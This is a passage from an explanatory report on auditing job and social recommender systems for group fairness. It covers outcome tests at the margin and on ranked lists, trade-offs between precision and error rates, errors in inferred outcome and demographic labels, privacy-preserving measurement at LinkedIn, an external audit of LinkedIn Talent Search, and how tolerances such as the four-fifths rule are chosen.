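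*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a review of the economic literature, calls finding the marginal people the main hurdle. A police officer doesn't record how close each decision to search a car was, but a recommender that stores its scores keeps a very similar record. The company that runs it therefore has a better test than economists normally have.

### Testing with the scores

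Yu and Saint-Jacques used LinkedIn's stored scores to audit InstaJobs, a system that tells members about newly posted jobs. They treated the members as the recommended side, because the system chooses whom to alert for each job. The outcome was 0 if a member didn't apply, an undisclosed value between 0 and 1 if the member applied but no recruiter paid attention to the application, and 1 if a recruiter did. The system alerted everyone whose predicted outcome was above a fixed threshold.

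The researchers sorted the alerted members by score, split them into ten equal bins and took the lowest bin, just above the threshold. Within it they fitted

outcome = a + b × (member is male) + c × (gender unknown) + d × score

The last term adjusts for differences in score inside the bin, so b is the difference in outcome between men and women with the same score. A narrow bin holds few people, but widening it brings in people who are not marginal. The bin can't extend below the threshold, because people there received no alert and so have no outcome.

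Men did better than women with similar scores, both in the marginal bin and above it. The system was underrating men relative to women, so some men who got no alert were probably better prospects than some women who got one. The researchers then simulated a corrected system that kept the number of alerts per job the same. More alerts went to men and to members of unknown gender, fewer went to women, and the total outcome rose by almost 1%. The gain is small because only people near the threshold gain or lose alerts. It is also an estimate, because the researchers had to assume that people below the threshold would behave like those just above it.

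An auditor of a ranked list has to compare the groups' outcomes at every score, because the list has no single cutoff. Each position is a slightly better or worse opportunity than the next, so a small change in anyone's score can matter. Yu and Saint-Jacques made this comparison for People You May Know, which suggests connections, and found that women had better outcomes than men with the same score, so the system was underrating women. The paper also reports that a corrected ranking would move men up, which contradicts its main finding and is probably a mistake.

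Comparing groups at the same score across a whole platform can also hide a disadvantage, because candidates compete only with others on the same list. Suppose men with a score of 0.3 succeed 30% of the time in every search. Women with that score succeed 40% of the time in searches for engineers and 20% of the time in searches for nurses, and equal numbers of them appear in each. Over all searches, these women succeed 30% of the time, the same as men, so the platform passes the audit. But if the nursing lists contain hardly any men, overrating women there gains them almost nothing, while underrating them on the engineering lists loses them places.

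*Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, avoids this by comparing items only within each list. It takes pairs of items from different groups with almost the same score, where the item from the group under test scores slightly lower, and averages the difference in outcomes over all such pairs. Because the scores are nearly equal, the average should be close to zero. A clearly positive average means that the ranker undervalues the group. The paper also proves that, when the difference in outcomes depends only on the difference in scores and the average stays positive for every small score gap, adding a little to the group's scores would improve the ranking by its own standard.

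### When the auditor sees only the list

Outside auditors rarely get the scores, and even a company's own staff may be unable to reconstruct the data behind an old ranking. They may have only the order of each list, each person's group and what happened afterwards. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, worked out exactly what an auditor can test with only this information.

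They call a ranker unbiased if it tries to put people with better outcomes nearer the top, whatever their group. Formally, it orders each list to make the expected value of

w(1)Y(1) + w(2)Y(2) + w(3)Y(3) + …

as high as it can, given what it knows. Y(r) is the outcome of the person in position r, and the weights w(r) shrink down the list. The nDCG measure fits this form once the auditor has divided each person's outcome by the best score their list could reach. An unbiased ranker must then satisfy, for each position r and each arrangement of groups on the list,

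E(Y(r) − Y(r + 1) | arrangement of groups) ≥ 0

The person in the higher position must do at least as well on average as the person just below, whichever groups the two belong to.

To prove the inequality, suppose it fails, so that when a woman is third and a man is fourth, the men average 0.25 and the women 0.20. A second ranker could copy the first but exchange these two people whenever this happens. With nDCG weights, third place counts 0.50 and fourth place 0.43, so each exchange raises the expected total by about 0.07 × 0.05, or 0.0035. The original ranker could have made the same exchanges, so it wasn't maximising the total. Checking neighbouring positions is enough, because if third place beats fourth on average and fourth beats fifth, third also beats fifth.

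No other test on the same data can do better. For any set of lists that satisfies every inequality, Roth and colleagues construct a case in which the ranker was unbiased. In that case, the ranker's only information was the average outcome of the person in each position, for each arrangement. Those averages never rise from one position to the next one down, so the order it chose was the best one available to it. An auditor without the ranker's information can't rule this case out, so any lists that pass could have come from an unbiased ranker.

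They might also have come from a slightly biased ranker. Suppose that a ranker takes 0.03 off every woman's expected outcome before sorting, and that neighbours on its lists differ by 0.05 on average after the deduction. A man ranked just above a woman then has a true expected outcome only 0.05 − 0.03, or 0.02, higher than hers on average. That is still positive, so the ranker passes. With a deduction of 0.07, the difference would be −0.02 and the ranker would fail. Longer candidate lists make the test more sensitive because neighbours are closer together. If expected outcomes are evenly spread, doubling the number of candidates roughly halves the typical difference between neighbours, and with it the largest bias the test can miss. Korevaar and colleagues' matched pairs are more sensitive for the same reason, since nearly tied scores justify almost no difference in outcomes.

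The test requires two adjustments. A list of 30 people from two groups has about a billion possible group arrangements, so Roth and colleagues condition only on the groups of the two people they are comparing. They also need to account for position, since the same person may get more clicks in third place than in fourth. If an experiment shows that the higher place multiplies outcomes by 1 + γ, the auditor multiplies the lower-ranked person's outcome by 1 + γ before comparing. Without this correction, people in higher places appear to do better because of their position, and the test misses bias it could otherwise detect.

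The researchers tried the test on InstaJobs because they could check the result against its stored scores. InstaJobs doesn't produce ranked lists, so they made some by sorting the members alerted about each of roughly 193,000 jobs by score and keeping the top 11. They then ran the test without using the scores. When a woman ranked just above a man, the man had the better outcome on average at all ten positions, and the difference was statistically significant at eight of them. The joint test for these pairs gave a p-value of 0.0004, so chance is a very poor explanation. When a man ranked just above a woman, he had the better outcome, as the higher-ranked member should. The stored scores confirmed the result, since men did better than women at the same score.

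That is good evidence that the test can detect a bias of this size, but it doesn't show how small a bias would have to be for the test to miss it. LinkedIn has since retired this version of InstaJobs.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn now uses the ranked-list test for race and ethnicity too. For most members, LinkedIn has only an estimated probability of belonging to each group, so each pair of neighbours in the list counts partly towards every combination of groups. If the upper person has a 0.7 probability of belonging to group a and the lower person a 0.4 probability of belonging to group b, the pair adds a weight of 0.28 to the comparison "a above b". Comparing all 15 pairs of the six racial and ethnic categories would need more data than is easily available, so the team combined Black, Hispanic and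 Native American members into one group and compared it with everyone else. In the member-ranking system they audited, neither group was significantly over-ranked or under-ranked at any of the top six ranks.

A non-negative result for all group pairs means that any bias was too small to make lower-ranked people do detectably better than the people ranked just above them. Osoba and colleagues treat it as meaning that the ranking is fair, which goes further than the theory allows. Merging groups can also hide a problem, for instance if a system underrates Black members and overrates Hispanic members by similar amounts.

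### Precision against other kinds of equality

When groups have different base rates (shares of people who would succeed), an auditor who chooses equal precision gives up some other forms of equality. Suppose two groups have 100 candidates each, of whom 50 in group 1 and 20 in group 2 would do well at interview. The site shows 50 people from group 1, 40 of whom would do well. The table gives three ways of treating group 2, each matching group 1 in one respect.

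| | Group 1 | Group 2, equal precision | Group 2, equal error rates | Group 2, equal selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People shown | 50 | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| Good candidates among them | 40 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| Precision | **0.80** | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Share of good candidates shown | **0.80** | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.90 |
| Share of other candidates shown | **0.20** | 0.05 | **0.20** | 0.40 |
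| Selection rate | **50%** | 20% | 32% | **50%** |

When both groups have equal precision, a weak candidate from group 1 is four times as likely to get a place as a weak candidate from group 2. Equal error rates remove that difference but lower group 2's precision to 0.50. If the site shows 50 people from each group, group 2's precision can't exceed 0.40, because group 2 has only 20 good candidates.

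The arithmetic behind this is short. Garg and colleagues start from two ways of writing the share of a group that is both good and shown:

precision × selection rate = recall × base rate

Recall here is the share of a group's good candidates that the site shows. If precision and selection rate are both equal across groups, recall has to be inversely proportional to the base rate. In the example, the site could show 20 people from each group, 16 of them good, but it would then find 80% of group 2's good candidates and only 32% of group 1's. Equal error rates and equal precision clash even more directly. Among the people shown, the ratio of good candidates to weak ones is

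(share of good candidates shown ÷ share of weak candidates shown) × (good ÷ weak candidates in the group)

Equal error rates make the first factor the same for both groups. The second factor is 1 for group 1 and 1/4 for group 2, so precision must differ between the groups unless the site shows no weak candidates or no good ones.

The best-known dispute of this kind, recounted in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023), concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that low-risk Black defendants were more likely than low-risk white defendants to be labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both could be correct, because ProPublica was measuring error rates and Northpointe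 was measuring predictive parity.

Patty and Penn connect equal error rates and predictive parity to the points of view of the people being judged. Equal error rates are fair to people before they are labelled because, provided preferences don't depend on group, someone who knows their own conduct but not yet their label has no reason to wish they belonged to the other group. Predictive parity is fair afterwards, when the label means the same thing for everyone who has it. On a job site, a good candidate whom the system hasn't yet scored cares about recall, the chance of getting onto a list, while a recruiter holding the list cares whether the people on it are equally worth interviewing.

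### Is precision the right choice?

Precision has a strong practical advantage because it uses only the people the site showed. Recall and error rates depend on how the others would have done if shown, which a job site never learns for most of them. A gap in precision at the margin also gives the operator a reason to act apart from ethics, because it means the system is choosing worse candidates over better ones. The simulated gain for InstaJobs illustrates this.

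Yu and Saint-Jacques add that marginal precision isolates the algorithm's contribution. Women may hold back from applying for jobs they are qualified for, and recruiters may be biased against them. Sending different alerts fixes neither problem, so the paper suggests changing the product instead, such as by telling applicants how they compare with the rest of the pool or by making experience more prominent than names and photographs.

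The same separation is also the measure's most serious weakness. If recruiters undervalue women, women will get worse outcomes than their abilities deserve, and a system that predicts those outcomes accurately will rank women lower and still pass every test of predictive parity. In the InstaJobs result, men got better outcomes than women with the same score, but part of the outcome was recruiters' attention, so the test can't distinguish men who were better candidates from men whom recruiters treated better.

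Predictive parity also doesn't stop a system from judging people by their group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* makes this point about Becker's marginal test, which detects bias against a group but not statistical discrimination, the use of group membership as evidence about an individual. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a site ignores everything about candidates except their group, and gives everyone in group 1 from the table a score of 0.5 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.2. Both scores are exactly right on average, and the group with the higher score has better outcomes, so the site satisfies even the repaired definition. If it then shows only people who score at least 0.4, none of the 20 good candidates in group 2 is ever recommended. An audit of group precision wouldn't flag group 2, because precision is undefined for a group with no recommendations.

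LinkedIn's Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that predictive parity may only maintain the status quo and can even harm underrepresented members, and they describe accepting this as a "conscious choice". Their example is a group whose members have rarely used the site. The system has little evidence that they succeed, so it gives them low scores and doesn't show them, and therefore never gets evidence of their success. A highly qualified member of the group goes unseen because other members rarely used the site in the past.

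They would keep equal treatment in the ranking algorithm and pursue more equal results through the product around it. One proposal is exploration, in which the site would rank people as usual in 95% of sessions and, in the other 5%, deliberately show members who might be qualified but about whom it knows too little. Those who do well would enter the training data, and the system would learn to recommend them without exploration. In one example, an AI researcher's suggested connections are 75% men and 25% women, and they hope that exploration might move the split to 65% and 35% while predictive parity still holds. They count the change as a success only if the total number of connections grows, for example from 75 men and 25 women to 75 men and 40 women.

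These figures are hypothetical, so they are evidence of the company's intentions but not of what exploration achieves. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also describe a problem that more exploration might not solve. If the split settles at 70% men and 30% women, it may reflect who is qualified, or the model may be too limited to learn from the new examples. One remedy they suggest is to raise a group's scores gradually and check whether the people who move up do as well as those they displace.

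According to the same paper, Meta also builds on predictive parity but focuses on people near the decision boundary, while Google aims to close gaps in false positive rates, which the table lists as the share of other candidates shown. An auditor can run more than one of these checks, but when base rates differ between groups, a system that passes one will usually fail another.

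## Where the outcome and group labels come from

For any measure, an auditor needs two labels for each recommendation: whether it was a hit, and which group the person belongs to. Auditors seldom observe either directly. Errors in the labels can cause a pair of groups to be flagged when both fare equally well, or to go unflagged when they don't.

### Stand-ins for relevance

Job sites don't record whether a vacancy really suited a job seeker, so auditors use clicks, applications or ratings instead. A click shows only that someone noticed a title and found it promising. An application is stronger evidence because it takes effort, but it also depends on the person's confidence and free time. A rating is a direct opinion, but most people rate very few vacancies.

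An auditor can also pay people to read a sample of user profiles and judge every item on each list. Every item then has a label, and the same standard applies to both groups. But the judges are guessing what somebody else wants, and when the items are themselves people, the judges may undervalue one group. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023) proposes a correction for this bias in relevance labels. The correction restored ideal ranking quality on MovieLens data, but the labels in that test were accurate apart from the group bias, which an auditor who doubts the judges can rarely assume.

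### Items that nobody rated

Most items on most lists have no rating, which would do little harm if ratings were missing at random. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) defines data as missing at random when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, and adds that recommender data easily violate this condition. One reason is that people tend to rate what they like, so dislikes are more likely to be missing (*Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning*, 2019).

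The usual shortcut is to count an unrated item as a miss, which can create a false gap between groups or hide a real one. If two groups' lists each have three relevant vacancies in every ten, but one group marks 80% of the relevant vacancies and the other marks 60%, the measured precisions are 0.24 and 0.18, and an auditor with a tolerance of 0.05 flags the pair. If groups A and D in the running example have true precisions of 0.300 and 0.235, but A's members mark 75% of the relevant vacancies and D's members mark 95%, the measured precisions are 0.225 and 0.223.

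Leaving out unrated items doesn't solve the problem. If two people each get ten vacancies, three of them relevant, and both rate 80% of the relevant ones, the person who rates 20% of the irrelevant ones has a precision of 2.4/3.8, or 0.63, among rated items. The person who rates 40% of the irrelevant ones has a precision of 2.4/5.2, or 0.46.

The standard remedy for missing labels is to estimate each label's propensity, the probability that the site records it, and weight the label by the inverse. If the site records labels for 60% of a group's relevant items, each of those labels counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67. To estimate propensities, researchers have often used a smaller set of ratings whose gaps are random, such as ratings of randomly chosen items. Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being rated. For an audit, it may be simpler to ask a random sample of each group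 to rate complete lists.

### Clicks and position

Clicks have a similar problem, because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom. The usual model, which *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) sets out, holds that a person clicks on an item only if they examine it and find it relevant:

P(click at position i) = θ(i) × P(relevant)

Here θ(i) is the chance that a person examines position i. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that position can affect the chance of a click more than relevance does.

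Joachims and colleagues introduced the correction in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016). It weights each click by 1/θ(i), so that a click in a place few people look at counts for more. In this example, the site shows one vacancy 1,000 times in first place and another 1,000 times in tenth place:

| Position | Chance of being seen | Clicks | Clicks ÷ chance | Corrected precision |
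|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 270 | 300 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 90 | 300 | 0.30 |

On raw clicks, the vacancy in first place looks three times as relevant. After the correction they are equal.

Position affects clicks on both sides of a recommender. If a site tends to put women's profiles lower on recruiters' lists, raw clicks make women look less relevant than men, even if recruiters who see the profiles like them equally. For people receiving recommendations, measuring precision at 10 by clicks makes it depend on the order within the ten. A group whose relevant vacancies are in positions 8 to 10 gets fewer clicks than a group with as many in positions 1 to 3. Position can also hide the fact that one group gets fewer relevant vacancies. If each member of one group has two relevant vacancies, both in positions with a 0.9 chance of being seen, and each member of another has three in positions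 with a 0.6 chance, both groups average 1.8 clicks per list, although their true precisions are 0.2 and 0.3.

Researchers estimate θ, the probability that a user examines a given position, by randomly shuffling some results or by fitting relevance and position effects together. Using the same values of θ for everyone can create a false gap between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another look at the fourth position, perhaps because more of the second group use phones, and the vacancy there is relevant to 30% of each group. The click rates are 0.18 and 0.12. Dividing both by the site-wide average θ of 0.5 gives 0.36 and 0.24, a gap of 0.12, although the vacancy is equally relevant to both groups. An auditor therefore needs to estimate θ separately for each group. Weighting clicks by 1/θ also makes results noisier, since one click in a position that 5% of people examine counts as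 20. The weights don't correct for clicks that people make on a top result only because they trust the ranking.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Asking people is the most direct way to learn their group, but LinkedIn's voluntary survey gave it the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its American members, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Among members who answered, 34.6% of white members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles, compared with 23.3% and 21.9% in a random sample of American members whose race was estimated by the method described below. The gap between white and Black members is similar in both groups, but the levels differ by about 11 percentage points, so a precision figure for the members who answered may not hold for the rest. The LinkedIn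 team considered adjusting the survey for who chose to respond but decided that the results would not be reliable enough to act on.

Official records don't depend on who chooses to answer. Outside auditors of advertising have relied on US voter files, but Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, note that only a few states publish voters' race.

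Without either source, auditors infer group membership. A first name is a fairly good guide to sex. For race in the United States, the most common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with a home area:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Both factors come from census tables. In an invented example from LinkedIn's team, a person called Diaz in one ZIP code has a 0.81 probability of being Hispanic and a 0.13 probability of being white. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a racial group. Badrinarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false, since Asian Americans called Kim may be more common in a city's Korean neighbourhood. BISG also reportedly works less well for younger people.

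Group labels inferred from photographs can also be wrong. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) cites the finding that facial analysis systems were less accurate at predicting gender from pictures of darker-skinned people. Airbnb has people judge race from users' names and photos. This makes sense for measuring discrimination by hosts, because a host who discriminates is reacting to the race they perceive.

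Location alone is the weakest evidence of a user's group. Twitter did not collect its users' race, so *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022) compared counties. It assigned tens of millions of American users to the county where they logged in most often and called a user "amplified" if their posts got more views than the median user's, after adjusting for followers and number of posts. The share of amplified users was about 1.5 percentage points lower where the white share of the population was 10 points higher. The paper reports no significant association for the Black share, although its table gives a small positive one with a confidence interval above zero. The Black share explained less than 1% of the variation between counties. The larger problem is that a county with many Black residents and many amplified users may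 have no amplified Black users, so the method can't give a precision, or even a view count, for any racial group.

### What labelling errors do to a gap

Suppose that an auditor of the running example has only inferred labels, and that 20% of the people labelled A are really in D and 20% of those labelled D are really in A. If the errors have nothing to do with how well the system serves people, the measured precisions are:

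labelled A: 0.8 × 0.300 + 0.2 × 0.235 = 0.287

labelled D: 0.2 × 0.300 + 0.8 × 0.235 = 0.248

The gap has shrunk from 0.065 to 0.039, and the pair passes the tolerance of 0.05. In general,

observed gap = (1 − e₁ − e₂) × true gap

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of each labelled group that really belong to the other. Here the factor is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.6. An auditor who knows the error rates can divide by 0.6 to recover 0.065, but has to widen the margin of error in the same proportion.

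The example treats the groups as similar in size, but labelling errors hide much more of the gap when sizes are unequal. A has 10,000 members and D has 120. A method that labels 95% of each group correctly would label 500 members of A as D, along with 114 real members of D. The group labelled D would then be 81% A, and the observed gap would be 0.012, less than a fifth of the true gap.

Labelling errors that correlate with precision can instead exaggerate a gap. Suppose the system's precision is 0.20 for the half of D with distinctive names and 0.27 for the other half. An auditor whose method identifies only people with distinctive names would measure a gap of about 0.10. Imana and colleagues describe a study of Uber users in which race inference sometimes overstated disparities and sometimes understated them, but could still help find their direction.

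### Errors in audits of advertising

Imana and colleagues worked out how such errors affect the standard outside test of ad delivery, which measures who sees an ad, not whether it was useful to them. The auditor runs two ads at the same time to the same audience, half of it from each group. One ad might be for a type of job that a biased system would steer towards white users, while the other is neutral. The auditor then compares the Black share of the people who saw each ad. Differences in who is online, or in what it costs to reach them, affect both ads equally, so a difference between the two shares points to the platform's algorithm.

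The researchers applied BISG to a sample of 100,000 people from North Carolina's voter file, which records race. They labelled people with a race when its probability passed 0.5. Of those labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, such errors never create skew in a paired test but always make real skew look smaller. If a platform delivers the first ad to Black users at 80% of the normal rate and to white users at 120%, the Black share of that ad's viewers, measured with true labels, is 10 percentage points below the neutral ad's. With the North Carolina error rates, the paper's formulas give a difference of only 3.3 points.

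The correction works backwards from the totals that the platform reports:

1. Measure the error rates of the inference method on people whose race is known.
2. Take the number of people labelled Black and the number labelled white who saw the ad. Given the error rates, these two totals determine the platform's overall delivery rate and its skew.
3. Use those to estimate how many viewers in each labelled group really belong to the other.
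4. Move them to the right group and repeat the test.

The researchers simulated this with an audience of 10,000, where about 650 people see each ad. The uncorrected test missed skew whenever the delivery rate for Black users was between roughly 74% and 92% of normal. A test using true labels would have detected this skew, and the corrected test did. Larger audiences and a stricter threshold for labelling people both narrowed the range of missed skew, but the stricter threshold excludes everyone whose name is a weak indicator of their race.

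The simulations are encouraging, but they use expected values and so leave out random noise, which the correction magnifies along with real skew. The test then treats the corrected counts as if the auditor had observed them, so some of its extra detections may be false alarms. Imana and colleagues leave uncertainty in the error rates to future work. Their method also assumes that the platform's skew depends on people's true race.

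### Measuring without seeing the labels

Even when a company has group labels, it may not want the engineers who build its recommenders to see them. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe a pipeline at LinkedIn in which the owner of a model requests an evaluation and gets back its fairness metrics, without access to the demographic data. Badrinarayanan and colleagues extend the idea to race and ethnicity. Their system involves two teams, a testing team that can estimate race and a product team that has the model's results, and works as follows:

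1. The testing team prepares a table with each member's ID and their probabilities of belonging to six racial and ethnic groups. Most rows come from BISG. For members who answered the survey, the team replaces about 5% of answers with a random different one, so that nobody can be sure any answer is real. It also lowers very high probabilities.
2. The product team prepares a table of member IDs and test results, such as whether a recommendation was a hit.
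3. Each team encrypts the IDs in both tables with its own secret key. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a member ends up with the same scrambled ID in both tables, and the testing team can match the rows without knowing whose they are. The product team also shuffles the testing team's rows before returning them.
4. The testing team unlocks the probabilities but not the test results. The results are in a form of encryption that allows it to add them up without reading them, and it calculates an average for each group, weighted by the probabilities.
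5. The product team decrypts those averages, which are all it ever sees.

Neither team can link a member to both a race estimate and a test result. Both delete the member-level data afterwards, and members can opt out. A governance process requires a minimum number of records and stops teams from repeating a test with a few people swapped, because that could expose individuals. The system can match two tables of 20 million members in under an hour. It works well for measuring precision because a group's precision is a weighted average of hits.

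Meta uses BISG for a related purpose in advertising. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how the company groups the people who saw an ad into batches, estimates each batch's racial make-up with added noise, and then clears the batch.

These designs protect privacy, but they don't make the labels more accurate. Weighting by probability can shrink the measured gap more than assigning each person to their most likely group. Suppose that half of the people in an audit have names that are 80% likely to belong to A, and the other half have names that are 80% likely to belong to D. With the precisions from the running example, the two halves average 0.287 and 0.248, so assigned labels give a gap of 0.039. Weighting counts everyone partly towards both groups and gives a gap of 0.023. The true gap is 0.065. LinkedIn's team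 lists better estimators as future work, along with a correction for the random answers. The correction is easier because the team chose the replacement rate itself.

### Auditing from outside

To measure precision, an outside auditor needs the recommendation lists, the outcomes and the group labels. The lists may be visible to anyone with an account, and the auditor can guess at the group labels. But outcomes, such as a recruiter's message to a candidate or an invitation to interview, are private and kept in the platform's records. Outside auditors therefore usually measure exposure instead.

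Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, did this for the tool that recruiters use to find candidates. They worked without LinkedIn's knowledge, using a subscription that costs $170 a month, shows up to 1,000 candidates per search and hides the details of people too distant from the account holder in LinkedIn's network. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. Forty searches were for job titles such as "pharmacist" in the New York area, each repeated on five days. The other 38 were detailed searches based on real job advertisements, narrow enough to collect nearly every result.

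The team inferred sex from first names, using national records of baby names and two commercial services, and could label all but 2.3% of candidates. Two of the researchers checked 5,700 profiles by hand, and 95% of the labels matched their judgements. Race was much harder to infer. Software that uses first and last names matched the researchers' judgements only 65.5% of the time across four categories. Merging these into "white" and "other" raised agreement to 72%, which is still too low for fine measurement.

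The main metric was skew, the logarithm of a group's share of the top k divided by its share of all candidates found. Zero means the shares match, and −0.259 means the group has 77% of the places its share of the candidates would imply. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group. In 2019 LinkedIn reported that re-ranking had improved its average MinSkew in the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011. Behzad and colleagues found −0.360 in the top 25 and −0.213 in the top 100, both significantly worse than LinkedIn's −0.011.

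That comparison shows that the lists are less balanced than LinkedIn had reported, but it isn't enough to show bias, because even a random order has negative skew. The logarithm penalises a shortfall more than it rewards an equal surplus. The averages for the top 25 in each type of search are more informative:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Job-title searches | −0.253 | 0.012 |
| Detailed searches | −0.144 | 0.040 |
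| Random order | −0.105 | −0.064 |

Women did worse than men in both types of search, by more than a random order would produce, though results varied widely between searches. In the detailed searches, the shortfall of women was greatest in the first 25 places and had mostly disappeared by the 100th. The team also measured churn, the share of a group's candidates in the top k on the first day who were no longer there on a later day. Women's churn was about 7 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 and 4 points higher in the top 50, with no significant difference further down. The results for race showed no consistent pattern.

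Exposure and churn don't determine precision. Suppose women are 40% of the candidates found, so a proportional top 25 would have ten women, but the list shows seven women and 18 men. Recruiters invite six of the men, a precision of 0.33. If they invite one, two or four of the women, precision for women is 0.14, 0.29 or 0.57, but the exposure audit gives the same result each time. Churn is also ambiguous, because a candidate may disappear from the list after an employer hires them or because the system reshuffled it.

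The shortfall is still a reason to ask for outcome data. LinkedIn's score combines how well a candidate fits the search with how likely they are to reply, so the system may be underrating women on either count, or predicting both correctly. A proportional list wouldn't show which is true either. The re-ranking method LinkedIn described in 2019 gives each place to the top scorer from whichever group is furthest below its share, without comparing men's scores with women's. Such a list could pass an exposure audit and still fail the test of equal outcomes at equal scores.

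Behzad and colleagues tried to create artificial profiles on LinkedIn, but its spam detection and identity checks made this difficult. They ask LinkedIn to give auditors direct access to search results, aggregate demographic data, and test accounts that real recruiters can't see. This access would make exposure audits more accurate, but it wouldn't show which candidates recruiters invited. Auditors could still measure precision using encrypted matching of the kind LinkedIn uses internally. Cryptographers designed such protocols for parties that don't share their data, so an outside auditor could hold the group labels while LinkedIn held the outcomes, and both would see only each group's precision.

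## How the tolerance is chosen

An auditor with reliable outcomes and group labels can measure a gap, but needs a tolerance to decide whether to flag it. Nothing so far in this report justifies the 0.05 in the running example. The auditor has to choose both the form of the rule and the number in it, and the form can change the verdict as much as the number.

### Four forms of tolerance

An absolute tolerance, such as 0.05, limits the difference between two precisions. A ratio tolerance limits the ratio between them, so under a rule of 0.8 the auditor flags a pair if one group's precision is less than 80% of the other's. An auditor can also flag any group whose precision falls too far below the overall average. A minimum standard sets a precision, such as 0.25, that every group must reach regardless of the other groups' precision.

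These rules often disagree. The table applies all four to pairs of equally large groups.

| Precision of the two groups | Gap at most 0.05 | Ratio at least 0.8 | At most 0.05 below the average | Each at least 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.03 | pass | flag | pass | flag both |
| 0.23 and 0.21 | pass | pass | pass | flag both |
| 0.30 and 0.22 | flag | flag | pass | flag the second |
| 0.90 and 0.82 | flag | pass | pass | pass |

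A ratio rule of 0.8 allows a gap of one fifth of the higher precision, so it is stricter than the absolute rule of 0.05 when the higher precision is below 0.25 and looser when it is above. On the French criteria-based lists, no group could fall more than 0.05 short of a click precision of 0.042, but the ratio rule would flag any group that clicked on less than 3.4% of its vacancies.

The overall average has a different weakness, which is that it includes the group under test. If a group makes up a share s of all users, then

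distance from the average = (1 − s) × gap between the group and everyone else

When each group's precision is compared with the average for all users, a larger disadvantaged group is less likely to be flagged. On a site where women are 80% of users and their precision is 0.10 lower than men's, women are only 0.02 below the average, so a tolerance of 0.05 doesn't flag them.

A minimum standard avoids both problems. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe LinkedIn's use of one in its check for people who receive recommendations. An operator also can't meet a minimum by making the best-served group worse off, whereas lowering A's precision from 0.300 to 0.285 would reduce the A–D gap to 0.050 and clear the flag. But a minimum of 0.25 would pass a site with a precision of 0.26 for one group and 0.60 for another.

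Auditors can combine forms of tolerance. In the protocol from *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the auditor sets one margin for the difference in level and another for the ratio. For precision, a sensible combination is a minimum standard plus a limit on the gap or ratio between groups, with a flag for any group that fails either.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 in these examples comes from American employment law. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule appears in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 30 of 60 male applicants and 14 of 40 female applicants, the rates are 50% and 35%. Their ratio is 0.7, so the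 agencies would generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

Under the same paragraph, a smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical. The guidelines apply to race, sex and ethnicity but not to age or disability.

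*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the 80% threshold to Californian guidance from 1972 and finds no official explanation for the number. By one account, some of those involved in the drafting wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. They also wanted a check that enforcement staff could carry out without a statistical test. Federal agencies later used the rule to decide which cases to pursue, when the EEOC had an estimated 80,000 investigations a year. In their published answers to questions about the guidelines, the agencies call it a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition".

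Courts have given the rule less weight than tests of statistical significance. Watkins and Chen describe a recent case in which a federal court held that an employer could meet the rule and still face a valid claim, because other tests showed a significant disparity. The federal office that monitors government contractors has dropped the rule from its compliance manual, and the main fair-lending regulations don't mention it.

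In June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer intended, and so press employers to take race into account. It still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from its rules on federal hiring. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in a final rule projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Rescission would not change Title VII, the underlying statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims over unequal effects.

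### From hiring law to software defaults

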